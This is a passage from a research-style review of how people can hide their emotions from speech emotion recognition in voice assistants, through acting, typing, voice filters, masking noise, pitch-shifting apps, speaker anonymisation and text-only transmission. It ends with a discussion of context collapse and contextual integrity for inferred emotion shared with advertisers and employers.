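No tone of voice reliably sounds neutral. To flatten their voice, speakers have to offset the effects of arousal exactly, and it is easy to overcorrect. A device calibrated to the speaker's normal voice might classify an unusually low, even command as sad or tired. People make similar judgements. In *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation*, the psychologist Bella DePaulo notes that people who try to be as passive as possible tend to seem inhibited, withdrawn and uptight.

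Pretending to feel a different emotion takes less physical control than suppressing emotion. An irritated speaker who pretends to be delighted can stay loud and high-pitched, and only has to sound more pleasant. Software judges pleasantness partly from words. In a voice-controlled game studied by Aslan and colleagues, some participants found that adding "please" to commands gave them more control over the ship. Wording may affect the pleasantness score more than tone of voice does, although nobody measured this in the game.

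Exaggeration works by making an angry tone less informative. Suppose someone is irritated during 10 per cent of their commands, and sounds angry in 90 per cent of those and in 10 per cent of the others. Half of their angry-sounding commands are then sincere. If they start to grumble for fun, and sound angry in 60 per cent of the commands they give when they are not irritated, only 14 per cent of the angry-sounding ones are sincere. However, an SER system will also label them angry far more often, so exaggeration would suit someone who wants to hide real irritation but not someone who worries about being wrongly labelled angry.

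Typing is the only one of the four that keeps the tone of voice from the device altogether. But it lacks the convenience of speech, and it may not be an option for people who cannot easily use a keyboard.

### Concealment and human listeners

Psychologists who study deception have tested concealment more directly, though with human judges. Zuckerman, Amidon and colleagues (1982), in *Face and Tone of Voice in the Communication of Deception*, asked 60 students to describe one person they liked, one they disliked, one they dominated and one they submitted to. The students described each person for one minute honestly, one minute while hiding their feelings, and one minute while pretending to feel the opposite.

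Nine judges then rated how the speakers really felt, on scales from 1 to 9. For some ratings they heard only the tone of voice, with the words filtered to be unintelligible, and for others they saw only the face. The table shows how much higher they rated speakers' liking for the person they liked than for the one they disliked, and speakers' dominance over the person they dominated than over the one they submitted to. A gap of zero would mean that the judges could not tell the difference.

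| What the judges had | Feeling | Honest | Concealing | Pretending the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | Liking | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Tone of voice | Dominance | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Face | Liking | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Face | Dominance | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The success of a tactic can be expressed as the share of the honest gap that it removes:

share hidden = 1 − (gap when hiding / gap when honest)

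By this measure, speakers who tried to conceal their feelings hid 82 per cent of the liking in their tone but only 54 per cent of the dominance. Those who pretended to feel the opposite hid 79 per cent of the liking and 25 per cent of the dominance. (The measure does not work for dominance in the face, because the gap was tiny even when speakers were honest.) How well someone can hide a feeling by acting therefore depends on the feeling. Dominance here means a relationship with another person, so it is not quite the dominance scale that SER systems use, but the result gives reason to doubt that a speaker could suppress all three SER scales equally well.

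Tone alone was a weak signal even when speakers were trying to convey their true feelings convincingly, with rating gaps of about 0.7 of a point on a nine-point scale. Judges could tell more when they also heard the words. Across the three kinds of description, the average gap for normal speech was 0.84 for liking and 1.39 for dominance, compared with 0.31 and 0.52 for tone alone. Someone who says only "turn off the light" does not reveal feelings through words in this way.

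Judges were also poor at noticing that someone was acting. Although they knew that speakers might be lying, they correctly classified descriptions as honest, concealing or deceptive 41 per cent of the time from tone and 38 per cent from the face. Guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

Zuckerman and colleagues nevertheless think tone of voice reveals more concealed feeling than the face does. They cite an earlier experiment in which people were better at suppressing and exaggerating expressions with their faces than with their voices, and were more aware of how well they were doing with their faces. A likely reason is that speakers get poor feedback on their voices. DePaulo points out that they never hear themselves as others do, because the sound reaches their ears by a different route. Players of the spaceship game had unusually good feedback because they could see the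 ship react. Most assistants show no emotion score, so a user who tries to sound calm cannot check whether it worked.

Trying hard to hide a feeling can make it easier to detect. DePaulo's review describes several experiments in which people who most wanted to get away with a lie were easier to catch, because of their manner rather than their words. Strong motivation causes further emotions that the liar must also hide. Some people respond by suppressing everything, and then look and sound as though they have something to hide. Others try to control every detail of behaviour that is normally automatic. This problem should seldom affect commands to a lamp, where little is at stake, but it could affect someone who fears that an employer will see the score.

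Practice helps speakers hide their feelings. In one study in DePaulo's review, experienced salespeople pitched products they liked and products they disliked. Judges who could usually detect the lies of less experienced people could not tell when the salespeople were lying, even with a hint to listen to the tone of voice.

### Denying a feeling out loud

A speaker has far more chances to slip in a minute of description than in a command. *Talking about Emotion* (Matejka, Kazzer and colleagues, 2013) tested single sentences. The researchers showed 30 people upsetting pictures, such as corpses and accidents, while a recorded voice suggested that they were feeling something. On cue, participants either agreed or said, "No, I do not feel anything looking at this picture!" The researchers asked them to be as convincing as possible. To keep the words constant, the researchers analysed only the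 German for "this picture", which ended every answer.

Average pitch was 229.4 hertz when people admitted a feeling and 228.8 when they denied one, a difference that was not significant. The electrical activity of the skin, a sign of arousal, did not differ either. Pitch was also practically the same for upsetting and neutral pictures, even though the upsetting ones had raised skin activity. If the pictures did not change pitch, the comparison doesn't show whether people can hide a feeling's effect on it.

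Matejka and colleagues did find a difference in voice quality. Denials had slightly more energy than admissions below 200 hertz and above 5,000. This fits the idea that emotion leaks through features that speakers don't monitor. But the researchers had not predicted which of 11 frequency bands would differ, and they call the result exploratory. The effort of contradicting the recorded voice might also explain the difference. Participants read a scripted denial and had no secret to protect.

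### Acted and spontaneous speech

Substitution requires a speaker to convincingly display an emotion they do not feel. Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, tested how well people do this in recordings averaging 1.9 seconds, about as long as a voice command. They took 80 neutrally worded fragments from German radio interviews with people who were angry, afraid, happy or sad. Actors and people without professional training, including teachers and students, then re-enacted the interviews. Both groups knew the situation and the emotion, and could repeat the text until they were satisfied.

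Listeners judged 73 per cent of the real fragments authentic, compared with 51 per cent of the amateurs' versions and 43 per cent of the actors'. The actors were therefore slightly easier to catch. Jürgens and colleagues suspect that speech training gives actors a distinctive articulation, whereas amateurs sound more like ordinary speakers. An irritated person at home might not need acting lessons to hide the feeling, but doesn't get several takes.

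Pitch varied more in the re-enactments than in the real interviews, with a standard deviation of 31 hertz for actors and 33 for amateurs, compared with 23 for the interviewees. Average pitch and speed did not differ. The published standard errors imply that the standard deviation varied between recordings by roughly 17 to 21 hertz. If the values follow normal distributions, a program that was given one acted and one real recording, and labeled the one with more variable pitch as acted, would be right about 64 per cent of the time. The program might also be detecting reading rather than acting, because the performers read from a sheet and the interviewees did not.

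Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, made a broader comparison using 1,877 clips in five languages from 23 collections. The posed clips were on average more intense than the spontaneous ones. The researchers then selected 117 clips matched for intensity, expecting that listeners would no longer hear a difference. But 32 listeners rated the spontaneous clips as more genuine, at 3.45 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.66 for the posed clips.

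The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Listeners heard a difference on average but didn't dismiss posed emotion as fake, since even the posed clips scored above the midpoint of the scale. The acoustic differences were modest in both studies. Juslin and colleagues compared 13 measurements in 428 clips. The pattern across emotions differed between posed and spontaneous speech for only five measurements at low intensity and three at medium intensity. In mild anger, for example, spontaneous speakers talked faster than posed ones. There were too few intense clips for this comparison.

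Listeners also agreed more about the emotion in spontaneous speech when it was more intense. On average, 72 per cent chose the most popular label for the most intense clips, compared with 46 per cent for the mildest. Agreement doesn't show that the label was correct, but the difference suggests that mild irritation needs less hiding than rage. DePaulo likewise expects people to be worse at faking an emotion when their real one is strong.

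These comparisons are seriously limited as evidence about concealment because the performers did not have to hide another emotion while they acted, and nobody measured what the spontaneous speakers felt. An irritated person who tries to sound cheerful has to work against the physical effects of irritation on their voice.

### Stress under a performed emotion

*How Psychological Stress Affects Emotional Prosody* (Paulmann, Furnes and colleagues, 2016) came closer to this situation. Five women counted backwards from 1,022 in steps of 13 for five minutes, starting again after every mistake. Their ratings of their own stress rose from 3.9 to 9.9 on a scale from 0 to 15. The women then read neutral sentences, such as "The fence was painted brown", in angry, disgusted, fearful, happy, pleasantly surprised, sad and neutral tones of voice. Four other women did the same without the arithmetic.

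Acting an emotion evidently did not hide the speakers' stress. Listeners could tell better than chance which sentences came from stressed speakers, whatever emotion the speakers were performing. A statistical classifier that used pitch, loudness and duration sorted 62.5 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

This is some of the best evidence that feeling leaks through acting, but it is weak. The stressed and unstressed sentences came from different women, so both the listeners and the classifier may have responded partly to differences between nine voices. Nobody asked the stressed women to hide their stress, and they might have managed it if they'd had a reason to.

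Listeners identified acted anger, disgust, fear and sadness less often in stressed speakers than in unstressed ones, but they identified acted happiness and surprise more often. Paulmann and colleagues traced part of the problem with negative emotions to loudness, which stressed speakers varied less than listeners expected. They found no such explanation for the positive emotions. Arousal may suit a cheerful performance, in which case an irritated speaker would do better to sound delighted than bored. This is only a guess, because the study had so few speakers.

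### Whether software can detect the act

There appears to be no published experiment in which people feel an emotion, try to keep it out of their voices, and have SER software score the result. The evidence about concealment comes from human judges and acoustic measurements, and neither shows what a modern encoder would detect. A direct test would record the same people giving the same commands when calm and when irritated, with and without an instruction to hide the irritation. The share of irritation hidden could then be calculated from SER scores in the same way as from Zuckerman and colleagues' ratings.

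Ordinary SER software may be easier to fool than those judges were, because it is often trained on acted speech. *MAJIC* (2026), a study of emotion recognition from speech and the movements that produce it, still uses this kind of data. Its 20 participants expressed emotions on request and then reported which emotion they had intended. The study uses those reports as labels and leaves more natural recordings to future work.

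Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, instead propose a system designed to look for concealment, but they have not yet built it and report no results. They note that no dedicated dataset records the emotion a person displays, the emotion they feel, and whether they are hiding it. They plan to collect one with video, sound and text, and to train a large language model on it. The labels for felt emotion would have to come from the participants' own reports or from the design of the experiment. Editing a sad face to look neutral would not count as concealment, because the person in the video is not hiding anything.

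Wang and Zhou also warn against treating every conflict between face, voice and words as concealment. People can have mixed feelings, express themselves in unusual ways, or create a mismatch on purpose. In *When Words and Bodies Disagree*, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2026), who design gestures for virtual characters, distinguish leakage from irony and from criticism softened by a friendly manner. Someone who says "oh, wonderful" in a flat voice when the wrong lamp comes on is being sarcastic and expects others to notice.

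Even if the proposed system works, a voice assistant without a camera could not use most of it, because the system relies on small facial movements and on video from before, during and after an interaction. A four-word command also gives the assistant little audio, and its words reveal almost nothing about feeling that the tone could contradict.

Wang and Zhou want to support people who mask their distress from a mental health coaching system. Some of those users would welcome the help, but others mask a feeling because they have decided not to share it. A detector could be intrusive even if it picked up only what Ekman and Friesen call a deception clue, which suggests that someone is hiding a feeling but doesn't reveal which one. The user would then have to explain why they sounded guarded.

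### Who can keep it up

To hide their feelings from a voice system by acting, speakers have to succeed every time, or nearly so. A person who gives 20 commands a day and controls their voice in 95 per cent of them still gives one unguarded command a day on average. The psychologist Gordon Allport believed that nobody could feign a whole expressive style for long. DePaulo observed in 1992 that this had not yet been tested. If he was right, the limit matters more with a household device that listens for months than with a stranger who listens for a minute. Workers whose employers monitor their calls may have to act for a whole shift.

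Some participants in the spaceship game disliked having to say things in a particular emotional way for a machine, and felt that this way of speaking belonged elsewhere. Aslan and colleagues ask who is controlling whom in such an exchange. They also warn of "performance anxiety". Anxiety makes it harder to sound calm, so the people who worry most about their voices may be among the least able to disguise them.

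How well speakers can hide feeling also depends on temperament. DePaulo reports that people whose feelings show easily cannot seem as inhibited as naturally reserved people, even when they try. But they tend to be good at posing emotions, unless they strongly feel something else. Flattening the voice may therefore suit reserved people, while expressive people might do better to feign another emotion.

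Some people have little choice about how they sound. DePaulo describes research in which certain speakers sounded dishonest even when they told the truth, and this effect was stronger for voices than for faces. A person with flattened speech may hide excitement without trying, but may be unable to sound cheerful enough to correct a system that keeps scoring them as sad. Aslan and colleagues did not compare people with and without speech impairments, so the size of this disadvantage is unknown. It would be greatest for people who also cannot type, because they must speak to the device. For them, software that alters the recording may be the only practical way to hide their tone.

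## Whether software can remove emotion from a voice

An emotion filter is software that alters the recording of a person's voice. A speaker may tire of hiding emotion, but the filter can process the hundredth command of the week in the same way as the first. It cannot simply destroy the recording, because the voice system still has to recognize the command, such as a request to turn off a light.

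### What a filter has to achieve

Let X be the original recording, E the emotion displayed in it, and X′ the version that leaves the filter. The designer's problem is:

minimise I(X′; E), subject to WER(X′) ≤ w

I(X′; E) is mutual information, the number of bits by which X′ reduces an observer's uncertainty about the emotion E. It is zero if X′ reveals nothing about E. WER is the word error rate, the number of words that a transcriber substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number spoken. The limit w is the highest word error rate the user will accept.

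Nobody can measure this information directly in real speech, so researchers usually run an emotion classifier on the filtered speech X′ and report how far its accuracy falls. That can be badly misleading. Suppose half of a person's commands are angry and half are calm, and a classifier labels 90 per cent of each correctly. A filter then makes every angry command sound calm and every calm one sound angry. Accuracy falls to 10 per cent, but an observer who works out what the filter does can swap the labels and be right 90 per cent of the time. The labels carry 0.53 bits of information about the emotion both before and after filtering. They would carry none at 50 per cent accuracy, which is what guessing achieves. A good filter therefore leaves an observer no better than chance. A score far below chance needs an explanation.

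How well software hides emotion in a voice depends on what the attacker knows. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023) sets out terms for this from research on hiding speakers' identities. An ignorant attacker does not know that the speech was altered. A semi-informed attacker has the same kind of filter and retrains their system on other recordings passed through it, but does not know the exact settings the user chose. An informed attacker also knows the settings. *Anonymizing Speech* treats the semi-informed attacker as the most realistic.

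A company that runs a voice assistant could easily become semi-informed. It could download a published filter, pass a collection of acted speech through it, keep the actors' emotion labels and train a new classifier on the altered recordings. It would not need a single labelled recording from the user. Privacy therefore depends on the best classifier that anyone could train:

remaining exposure = highest accuracy on X′ that any classifier can reach

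A test with one fixed classifier gives only a minimum for how much emotion can still be recovered, because an attacker who knows how the voice was altered may recover more. Srivastava, Vauquier and colleagues (2019) found this pattern for speaker identity in *Evaluating Voice Conversion-based Privacy Protection against Informed Attackers*. None of the three voice conversion methods they tested effectively protected speakers against an attacker who knew the type of conversion and how the user had applied it. Less knowledgeable attackers had more trouble.

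### Rebuilding the voice as neutral

Aloufi and colleagues built their 2019 filter, Emotionless, around a vocoder, a program that takes speech apart and puts it back together. The vocoder describes each 5-millisecond slice of a recording by its pitch, spectral envelope (how energy spreads across frequencies) and noisiness. A neural network changes the envelope of an emotional recording to resemble that of a neutral one, and the vocoder produces new speech from the changed description.

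The network is a CycleGAN, which can learn from unmatched groups of emotional and neutral recordings. One part, a generator, turns emotional speech into neutral speech. A discriminator tries to tell the generator's output from real neutral speech, and the generator improves by fooling it. A second generator and discriminator do the same in the opposite direction. Training minimises:

total loss = adversarial loss + λ × cycle loss

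The adversarial loss is high when the discriminators can distinguish generated recordings from real ones. The cycle loss is high when a recording differs from the original after passing through both generators, from emotional to neutral and back. The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses.

The cycle loss helps keep the words intact, but it may work against privacy. Because Aloufi and colleagues put different emotions into a single "emotional" group, the second generator can rebuild a happy recording rather than an angry one only if the neutral version keeps some trace of happiness. Training may therefore reward the first generator for leaving that trace. They did not test whether this happens.

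They tested the filter on just over 40 acted recordings from RAVDESS, using happiness and anger as examples. Emotion recognition accuracy fell by 96 per cent, and Google's transcriber had an average word error rate of 35 per cent on the filtered speech. The classifier was then right at most 4 per cent of the time, whether the 96 per cent means percentage points or a proportion of the original accuracy. Guessing among its eight labels would have scored 12.5 per cent. The classifier probably scored lower because it labelled most of the altered recordings neutral, as the filter was designed to make it do. The filter therefore worked against this classifier, but the test does not show that it removed the anger, because nobody retrained the classifier on filtered speech.

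Removing emotion also led to many transcription errors. If errors affected each word independently, a WER of 35 per cent would leave all four words of "turn off the light" correct only 18 per cent of the time (0.65⁴). Real errors tend to cluster in bad recordings, so more commands would be transcribed correctly, and a program that needs only "off" and "light" would work more often. Even so, few people would keep a device that failed so often.

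Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019), in *Emotion Filtering at the Edge*, ran the same approach on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, so that only the altered speech would leave the home. They trained the network on 96 recordings, using a larger machine, and tested it on 22 others with different wording. The filtering cut emotion recognition by about 91 per cent but raised WER from 5.27 to 20.67 per cent. By the same rough calculation, the chance of getting all four words right fell from 81 to 40 per cent.

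The filter was also slow, increasing the time to load and upload a file from about 20 seconds to 41. The small computer altered the voice about as well as the larger machines did, so the delay was due to limited processing power, which has since become cheaper.

Both sets of figures are now out of date. Resynthesised speech now loses far fewer words. Several systems in a 2024 contest for hiding speakers' identities had a WER between 2 and 5 per cent, although on clean audiobook recordings, which are easier to transcribe than acted emotion. Emotion recognition has also improved since the 2019 tests, which came before SER systems built on encoders such as wav2vec 2.0. The 96 and 91 per cent figures come from testing an older kind of classifier on two small sets of acted recordings, so they are weak evidence of what a provider could infer in 2026.

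### Covering the command with noise

Emotionless has to process the recording before the provider gets it, but the owner of an Amazon Echo can't alter a recording before it is sent. *Privacy against Real-Time Speech Emotion Detection* (Testa, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes DARE-GP, a system that avoids this problem by adding sound to the room. When it hears the wake word, it plays three quiet tones from a small loudspeaker that touches the smart speaker, so the microphone records the tones together with the command.

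The tones lie between 100 and 4,000 hertz, within the range of speech, and last 2.5 to 4 seconds. They are meant to cover the frequency bands in which the members of a particular household show emotion. Contact with the casing lets the sound travel through the device itself, so smart speakers that focus on sound from the user's direction are less likely to suppress it.

Testa and colleagues found the tones with a genetic search, which imitates selection in breeding. The program starts with a population of candidate noises, each defined by the pitch, loudness, starting time and length of its tones. It mixes every candidate with labelled recordings and scores the results:

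fitness = deception × transcription

The deception score is the average drop in a stand-in classifier's score for the correct emotion, plus a bonus of 50 for each recording the classifier now gets wrong. Because the classifier's scores run only from 0 to 1, the bonus dominates and steers the search toward causing new mistakes rather than making existing ones worse. The transcription score is zero if any recording loses its correct transcript or if the transcriber's confidence falls below a threshold. Otherwise it is 1 minus the average loss of confidence. The two scores are multiplied, so a noise loud enough to drown out the speaker gets a total of zero.

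The program then draws candidates in groups of three and keeps the fittest of each group. It swaps settings between some of these and randomly shuffles the settings of a few. After 40 rounds on RAVDESS, Testa and colleagues ran another 10 on recordings of the people the noise was meant to protect, in this case two actresses from a Canadian collection called TESS.

The success rate was the share of recordings that the classifier got wrong and the transcriber got right. In a digital test on seven classifiers that had not been used in the search, the noise had a success rate of 67 to 85 per cent against six of them and 30 per cent against wav2vec. The wav2vec result matters most for current systems because wav2vec and related models have largely replaced the older designs.

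Testa and colleagues played the actresses' recordings to an Amazon Echo and an Echo Dot and downloaded what the devices had recorded. The word error rate stayed below 2 per cent. The noise masked the emotion in about 81 per cent of recordings from 30 centimetres away, and in 71 per cent when the Dot was 2.7 metres from the voice. The loudest noise was 50 decibels, quieter than conversation, in a room with a background level of 46. In a survey of 19 students, only one found it somewhat distracting. When a Raspberry Pi triggered the noise automatically, it started 0.15 seconds after the wake word, and the success rate fell only from 76 to 73.8 per cent. The emotion labels came from the researchers' software, so these figures do not show what Amazon could infer.

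Testa and colleagues tested three ways a provider might try to undo the noise: resampling the audio, converting it to a compressed representation and back, and cutting out the narrow bands that contained the tones. None reduced the success rate by more than about 9 percentage points. The tones overlap with speech, so cutting them out also removes part of the voice.

The researchers did not test retraining, but ruled it out by assuming that the provider has no unaltered recordings of the user, no correct emotion labels for the altered ones and no access to the household's exact tones. These assumptions seem too generous to the protection. A provider could generate hundreds of noises with the published method, mix them with acted speech that already has labels, and train a classifier to cope with such noise. It might also recover the household's own tones, which are the same in every command.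 The tones last longer than a 1.5-second request, so they would be audible on their own if the device kept recording after the speaker had finished. A household that had used a smart speaker for a year before buying the protection would already have given the provider a year of unaltered recordings.

Another drawback of DARE-GP is that any wrong label counts as a success, even if a calm command is labelled "angry". For one classifier, more than 68 per cent of the wrong labels were "angry" or "surprised". Someone who installed the system to hide their bad moods from an insurer could end up with a record of anger they never felt. A filter that made classifiers label every command "neutral" would avoid this, but it would be harder to achieve with added noise alone.

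Tones developed on one group of speakers also did not work on new speakers until the search had adapted them. This adaptation needs recordings with emotion labels, so a household would have to supply examples of its members sounding angry or sad before it could hide those emotions. Testa and colleagues suggest that an existing classifier could do the labelling.

### Changing pitch and tempo with an app

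Ordinary audio editors are the only tools discussed here that anyone can already install. *Exploring Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses Against Emotion Inference Attacks* (2025) examines apps such as Up Tempo, which has sliders for changing pitch and speed and had more than a million Android downloads by November 2024. The researchers altered acted recordings and tested them on a small neural network, which had reached 97 per cent accuracy on unaltered speech, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

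They conclude that both "consistently failed" to infer the emotion, but their tables are less clear-cut. For the two RAVDESS actors whose recordings they altered at random, the network named the right emotion for 12 of 52 recordings (23 per cent) and GPT-4o for 7 (13 per cent). Guessing among eight emotions would give six or seven. The editing severely reduced the network's accuracy, but not quite to chance. GPT-4o's score is harder to interpret because there is no score for unaltered speech to compare it with. Other audio language models do little better than chance on acted speech with neutral wording, so GPT-4o might have failed without any editing.

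A fixed change of pitch offers almost no protection against an observer who knows about it. Raising a voice by k semitones multiplies every frequency by 2^(k/12). With k = 8, a calm command at 120 hertz rises to about 190, and an irritable one at 150 hertz rises to about 238. The two are still 3.9 semitones apart. A provider that has heard a few weeks of shifted commands can treat 190 hertz as the user's normal pitch and detect irritation as before. Because the change is nearly reversible, it leaves I(X′; E) almost unchanged.

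Choosing a new setting at random for every command would hide the average pitch better. If the shift could fall anywhere from 8 semitones down to 8 up, its standard deviation would be 4.6 semitones, more than the difference between the calm and irritable commands. But the shift applies to the whole command, so the rises and falls within it stay the same size in semitones. Random changes of tempo similarly hide the overall speed but leave the relative lengths of the words unchanged. An encoder that processes the whole waveform could use both the rises and falls in pitch and the relative word lengths. The researchers leave reversibility to future work, and they did not measure word error rate.

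Editing also takes time and requires a recording. It could suit people who send voice messages or upload interviews, but it is impractical for commands such as "turn off the light", which users would have to record, adjust with two sliders and play back to the device. In Testa and colleagues' survey, 37 per cent of the students were unwilling to use even an automatic version, in which a program records the command, alters it and replays it.

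GPT-4o is the only audio language model among the observers in these filter tests, and its test relied on the answers it gave. Those answers are not enough to show that a filter removed the emotion, because tone can remain in a model's internal activations even when its answer is wrong. A stricter test would feed filtered speech to the model and train a small classifier to identify the tone from those activations. The filter would pass only if the classifier did no better than chance on new speakers.

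### Hiding who is speaking

Most research on voice privacy tries to hide speakers' identities rather than their emotions, and recent work deliberately preserves the emotion. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 contest in which each system had to make speech sound as if someone else had said it, while preserving the words and the emotional state. The organisers had call centres in mind, where a company may want an outside firm to analyse callers' emotions without learning who the callers are.

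The contest used three measures. The equal error rate (EER) is how often an attacker wrongly judges whether two recordings come from the same person, at the setting where false matches are as common as missed ones. An EER of 50 per cent means the attacker is guessing. The word error rate (WER) measures the loss of words. Unweighted average recall (UAR) is the share of recordings whose emotion a classifier recognises, calculated separately for anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech and then averaged. Guessing gives a UAR of 25 per cent.

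Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. The table compares four of them with unaltered speech.

| System | Method | EER | WER | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original speech | 4.6% | 1.85% | 71% |
| T9 | Blends other people's voices and adds back the emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |
| T10-2 | Splits speech into compressed codes and replaces the speaker's part | 40.4% | 3.2% | 60.8% |
| T8-5 | Picks one of two methods at random for each recording | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
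| T8-1 | Transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read the text | 49.5% | 3.75% | 30.6% |

The contest ranked systems higher for a high UAR, so it rewarded preserving emotion, which an emotion filter should remove. T9 and T10-2 preserved most of the recognisable emotion and would be poor choices for someone who wanted to hide irritation. T8-1 was among the worst systems at preserving emotion, so it would be the best of the four for this purpose. The T10-2 entry also did not follow a rule about preparing the attacker's training data, which may have inflated its EER.

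Identity and emotion are hard to separate. *Privacy versus Emotion Preservation Trade-offs in Emotion-Preserving Speaker Anonymization* (2024) reports that software for recognising speakers and emotions relies on overlapping features of speech. This explains why systems that hide identity well tend to distort the emotion in a voice unless their designers add something to protect it. It is also a reason to be wary of emotion filters that leave the speaker easy to identify, as the 2019 filters were meant to, because some of the features that identify the speaker may still convey emotion.

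Designers now work hard to preserve emotion, as *StreamVoiceAnon+* (2026) shows. The system alters speech as it arrives, so people could use it in live conversation. During training, it receives a sample of a person's voice in one emotion and must produce that person's speech in another, which stops it from copying the sample's emotion. It reached a UAR of 49.2 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for the system it builds on, with no added delay.

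The contest organisers retrained the identity attacker on the output of every system, but they trained the emotion classifier only on original speech. That makes sense if the aim is to check that ordinary software still works on the altered voice, but a low UAR then does not prove that the emotion has gone. Many systems made sadness especially hard to recognise, and some, such as T8-1, brought its recognition rate close to zero. A classifier trained on the altered voices, which tests of emotion filters lack, might still detect some of that sadness.

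Retrained attackers greatly weakened the systems that hide a speaker's identity, and stronger attackers weakened them further. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) invited teams to break seven of these systems, because a fair assessment needs the strongest possible attacker. Four of the seven initially had an EER of at least 40 per cent, which the best attacks cut to around 20 per cent. (Tomashenko and colleagues put the result just above 20 in one place and below it in another.) Those systems had already been tested against an attacker who knew the method and had retrained, a test that DARE-GP and the 2019 filters never faced. The emotion protection reported for DARE-GP and the filters would probably shrink at least as much under similar attacks.

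*The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, again requires systems to hide the speaker's identity and preserve emotion, and extends the task to French, Spanish and German. It also specifies a stronger attacker, which trains on about 9,000 hours of artificially converted voices before adapting to each system.

Hiding the speaker's voice does little for someone at home, because each command arrives through an account with a name and usually a payment card attached, so the provider knows whose household it came from. But emotion is easier to detect when the provider knows how the user normally sounds, and an anonymiser could make that harder to learn by giving each command a different artificial voice. The contest did not measure this effect.

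### Sending only text

The simpler approach in T8-1 is to turn speech into text, discard the recording and generate a new voice from the text alone. A household device could transcribe the speech, discard the recording and send the provider only the words.

This gives a guarantee that no filter in this section can match. If T is the transcript, and everything the provider receives comes from T, then:

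I(anything the provider computes; E) ≤ I(T; E)

Retraining a classifier cannot overcome this limit, because the speaker's tone of voice never leaves the device. T8-1's UAR of 30.6 per cent is still slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The difference could come from chance or from the words, since the actors in that collection held emotional conversations.

What remains is the wording. "Turn off the stupid light" is just as rude in writing. Even polite habits can reveal something. Suppose a person is irritated during 10 per cent of their commands, and says "please" in 80 per cent of the calm ones but only 40 per cent of the irritated ones. When the "please" is missing, the chance that they are irritated rises from 10 to 25 per cent:

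(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

The provider also sees when each request arrives, and three identical requests within a minute suggest annoyance, whatever the tone of voice. But most household commands reveal little about the speaker's emotions. Testa and colleagues cite a study of Google Home and Alexa in which fewer than 10 per cent of interactions were conversational. That share may be higher for newer assistants, which invite people to talk at length, and long conversations contain far more emotional wording than commands.

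Text hides more than emotion. In the HearSay tests by Wang and colleagues, the best models beat random guessing on most personal attributes when they had the recordings. From transcripts alone, even the best results were well below random guessing. A person who switches to text to hide irritation would therefore also hide much of what their voice reveals about their body and background.

Computing power is a smaller practical obstacle than it was in 2019, because people can run Whisper, the transcriber in T8-1, on their own computers. A bigger obstacle is that the owner of a closed smart speaker cannot insert a transcriber between the microphone and the internet. The manufacturer would have to provide one, and the owner would have to trust that the audio stays at home. On a phone or computer, a user can dictate into a separate program and send the text to an assistant that accepts typed messages.

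Local transcription may work poorly for some people. The contest measured WER on clean recordings of people reading audiobooks, and Tomashenko and colleagues point out that this collection contains no children's speech and no speech affected by illness. People whose speech was altered by a stroke may have the strongest reason to keep an SER system from scoring their voices, but a small transcriber may also get their words wrong most often. The provider's larger model cannot correct those mistakes without the audio.

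Sending only text also removes useful information carried by tone, such as the urgency of a request. Users could restore some of it by adding words such as "quickly" or "it's urgent". A phone could also run SER itself, show the user the result and, if the user agrees, send a single label such as "urgent". The label might be wrong, but the user would see it before it was sent.

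## Where the inferred emotion goes and what it is used for

A speaker can check a label such as "urgent" before a phone sends it, but cannot know what the company will infer from a recording, because the company can score it later, keep the score and share it. Downstream stakeholders are those beyond the immediate device who receive or act on an inferred emotion, such as employers, advertisers or insurers. On the performance view, who these recipients are matters more than how accurate the software is.

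### Audiences the speaker did not choose

The internet researchers Alice Marwick and danah boyd popularised the term "context collapse" in a study of Twitter users. In person, people adjust how they talk depending on who is present. On Twitter, one message could reach a user's relatives, colleagues and strangers, so users had to imagine an audience and guess what would suit everyone in it. Some held back anything that one of those groups might take badly.

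Twitter users at least knew that they were publishing. A person who snaps at a kitchen speaker is talking to a device, perhaps with family in the room, and anyone else who learns of the outburst does so later and gets only a score. Unlike the family, they don't know that a pan had just boiled over or that the person apologized two minutes later. Aslan and colleagues point out that speech also lets a system follow someone's emotions from one setting to the next, connecting parts of life that the person may keep separate.

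Context collapse describes the new audiences but not which of them are illegitimate. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is an attempt to settle that. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, summarise it as the view that people have privacy when information flows according to the norms of each setting. For example, a patient expects a doctor to describe a symptom to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

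Nissenbaum describes a flow of information with five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender, who passes it on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the type of information
- the terms of transmission, such as confidentiality, consent or payment

Suppose a tired parent snaps "turn off the light" at the kitchen speaker, and the maker's software scores the command as angry. An advertiser pays to reach people in that state, and the parent's employer gets a monthly stress score through a wellness scheme linked to the same account. Each transfer can change who has information about the parent's emotions and what it is used for.

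| Flow | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Type of information | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone heard in the kitchen | Parent | Parent | Family | A passing bad mood | Discretion, and usually forgiveness |
| Command to the speaker | Parent | Parent | Device maker | An instruction about a lamp | Use it to turn off the lamp |
| Label on the command | Parent | The maker's own software | Device maker | Inferred anger | Whatever the privacy policy allows |
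| Advertising | Parent | Device maker | Advertiser | Membership of an "irritable" audience | Payment |
| Wellness scheme | Parent | Device maker | Employer | A stress score | A contract between two companies |

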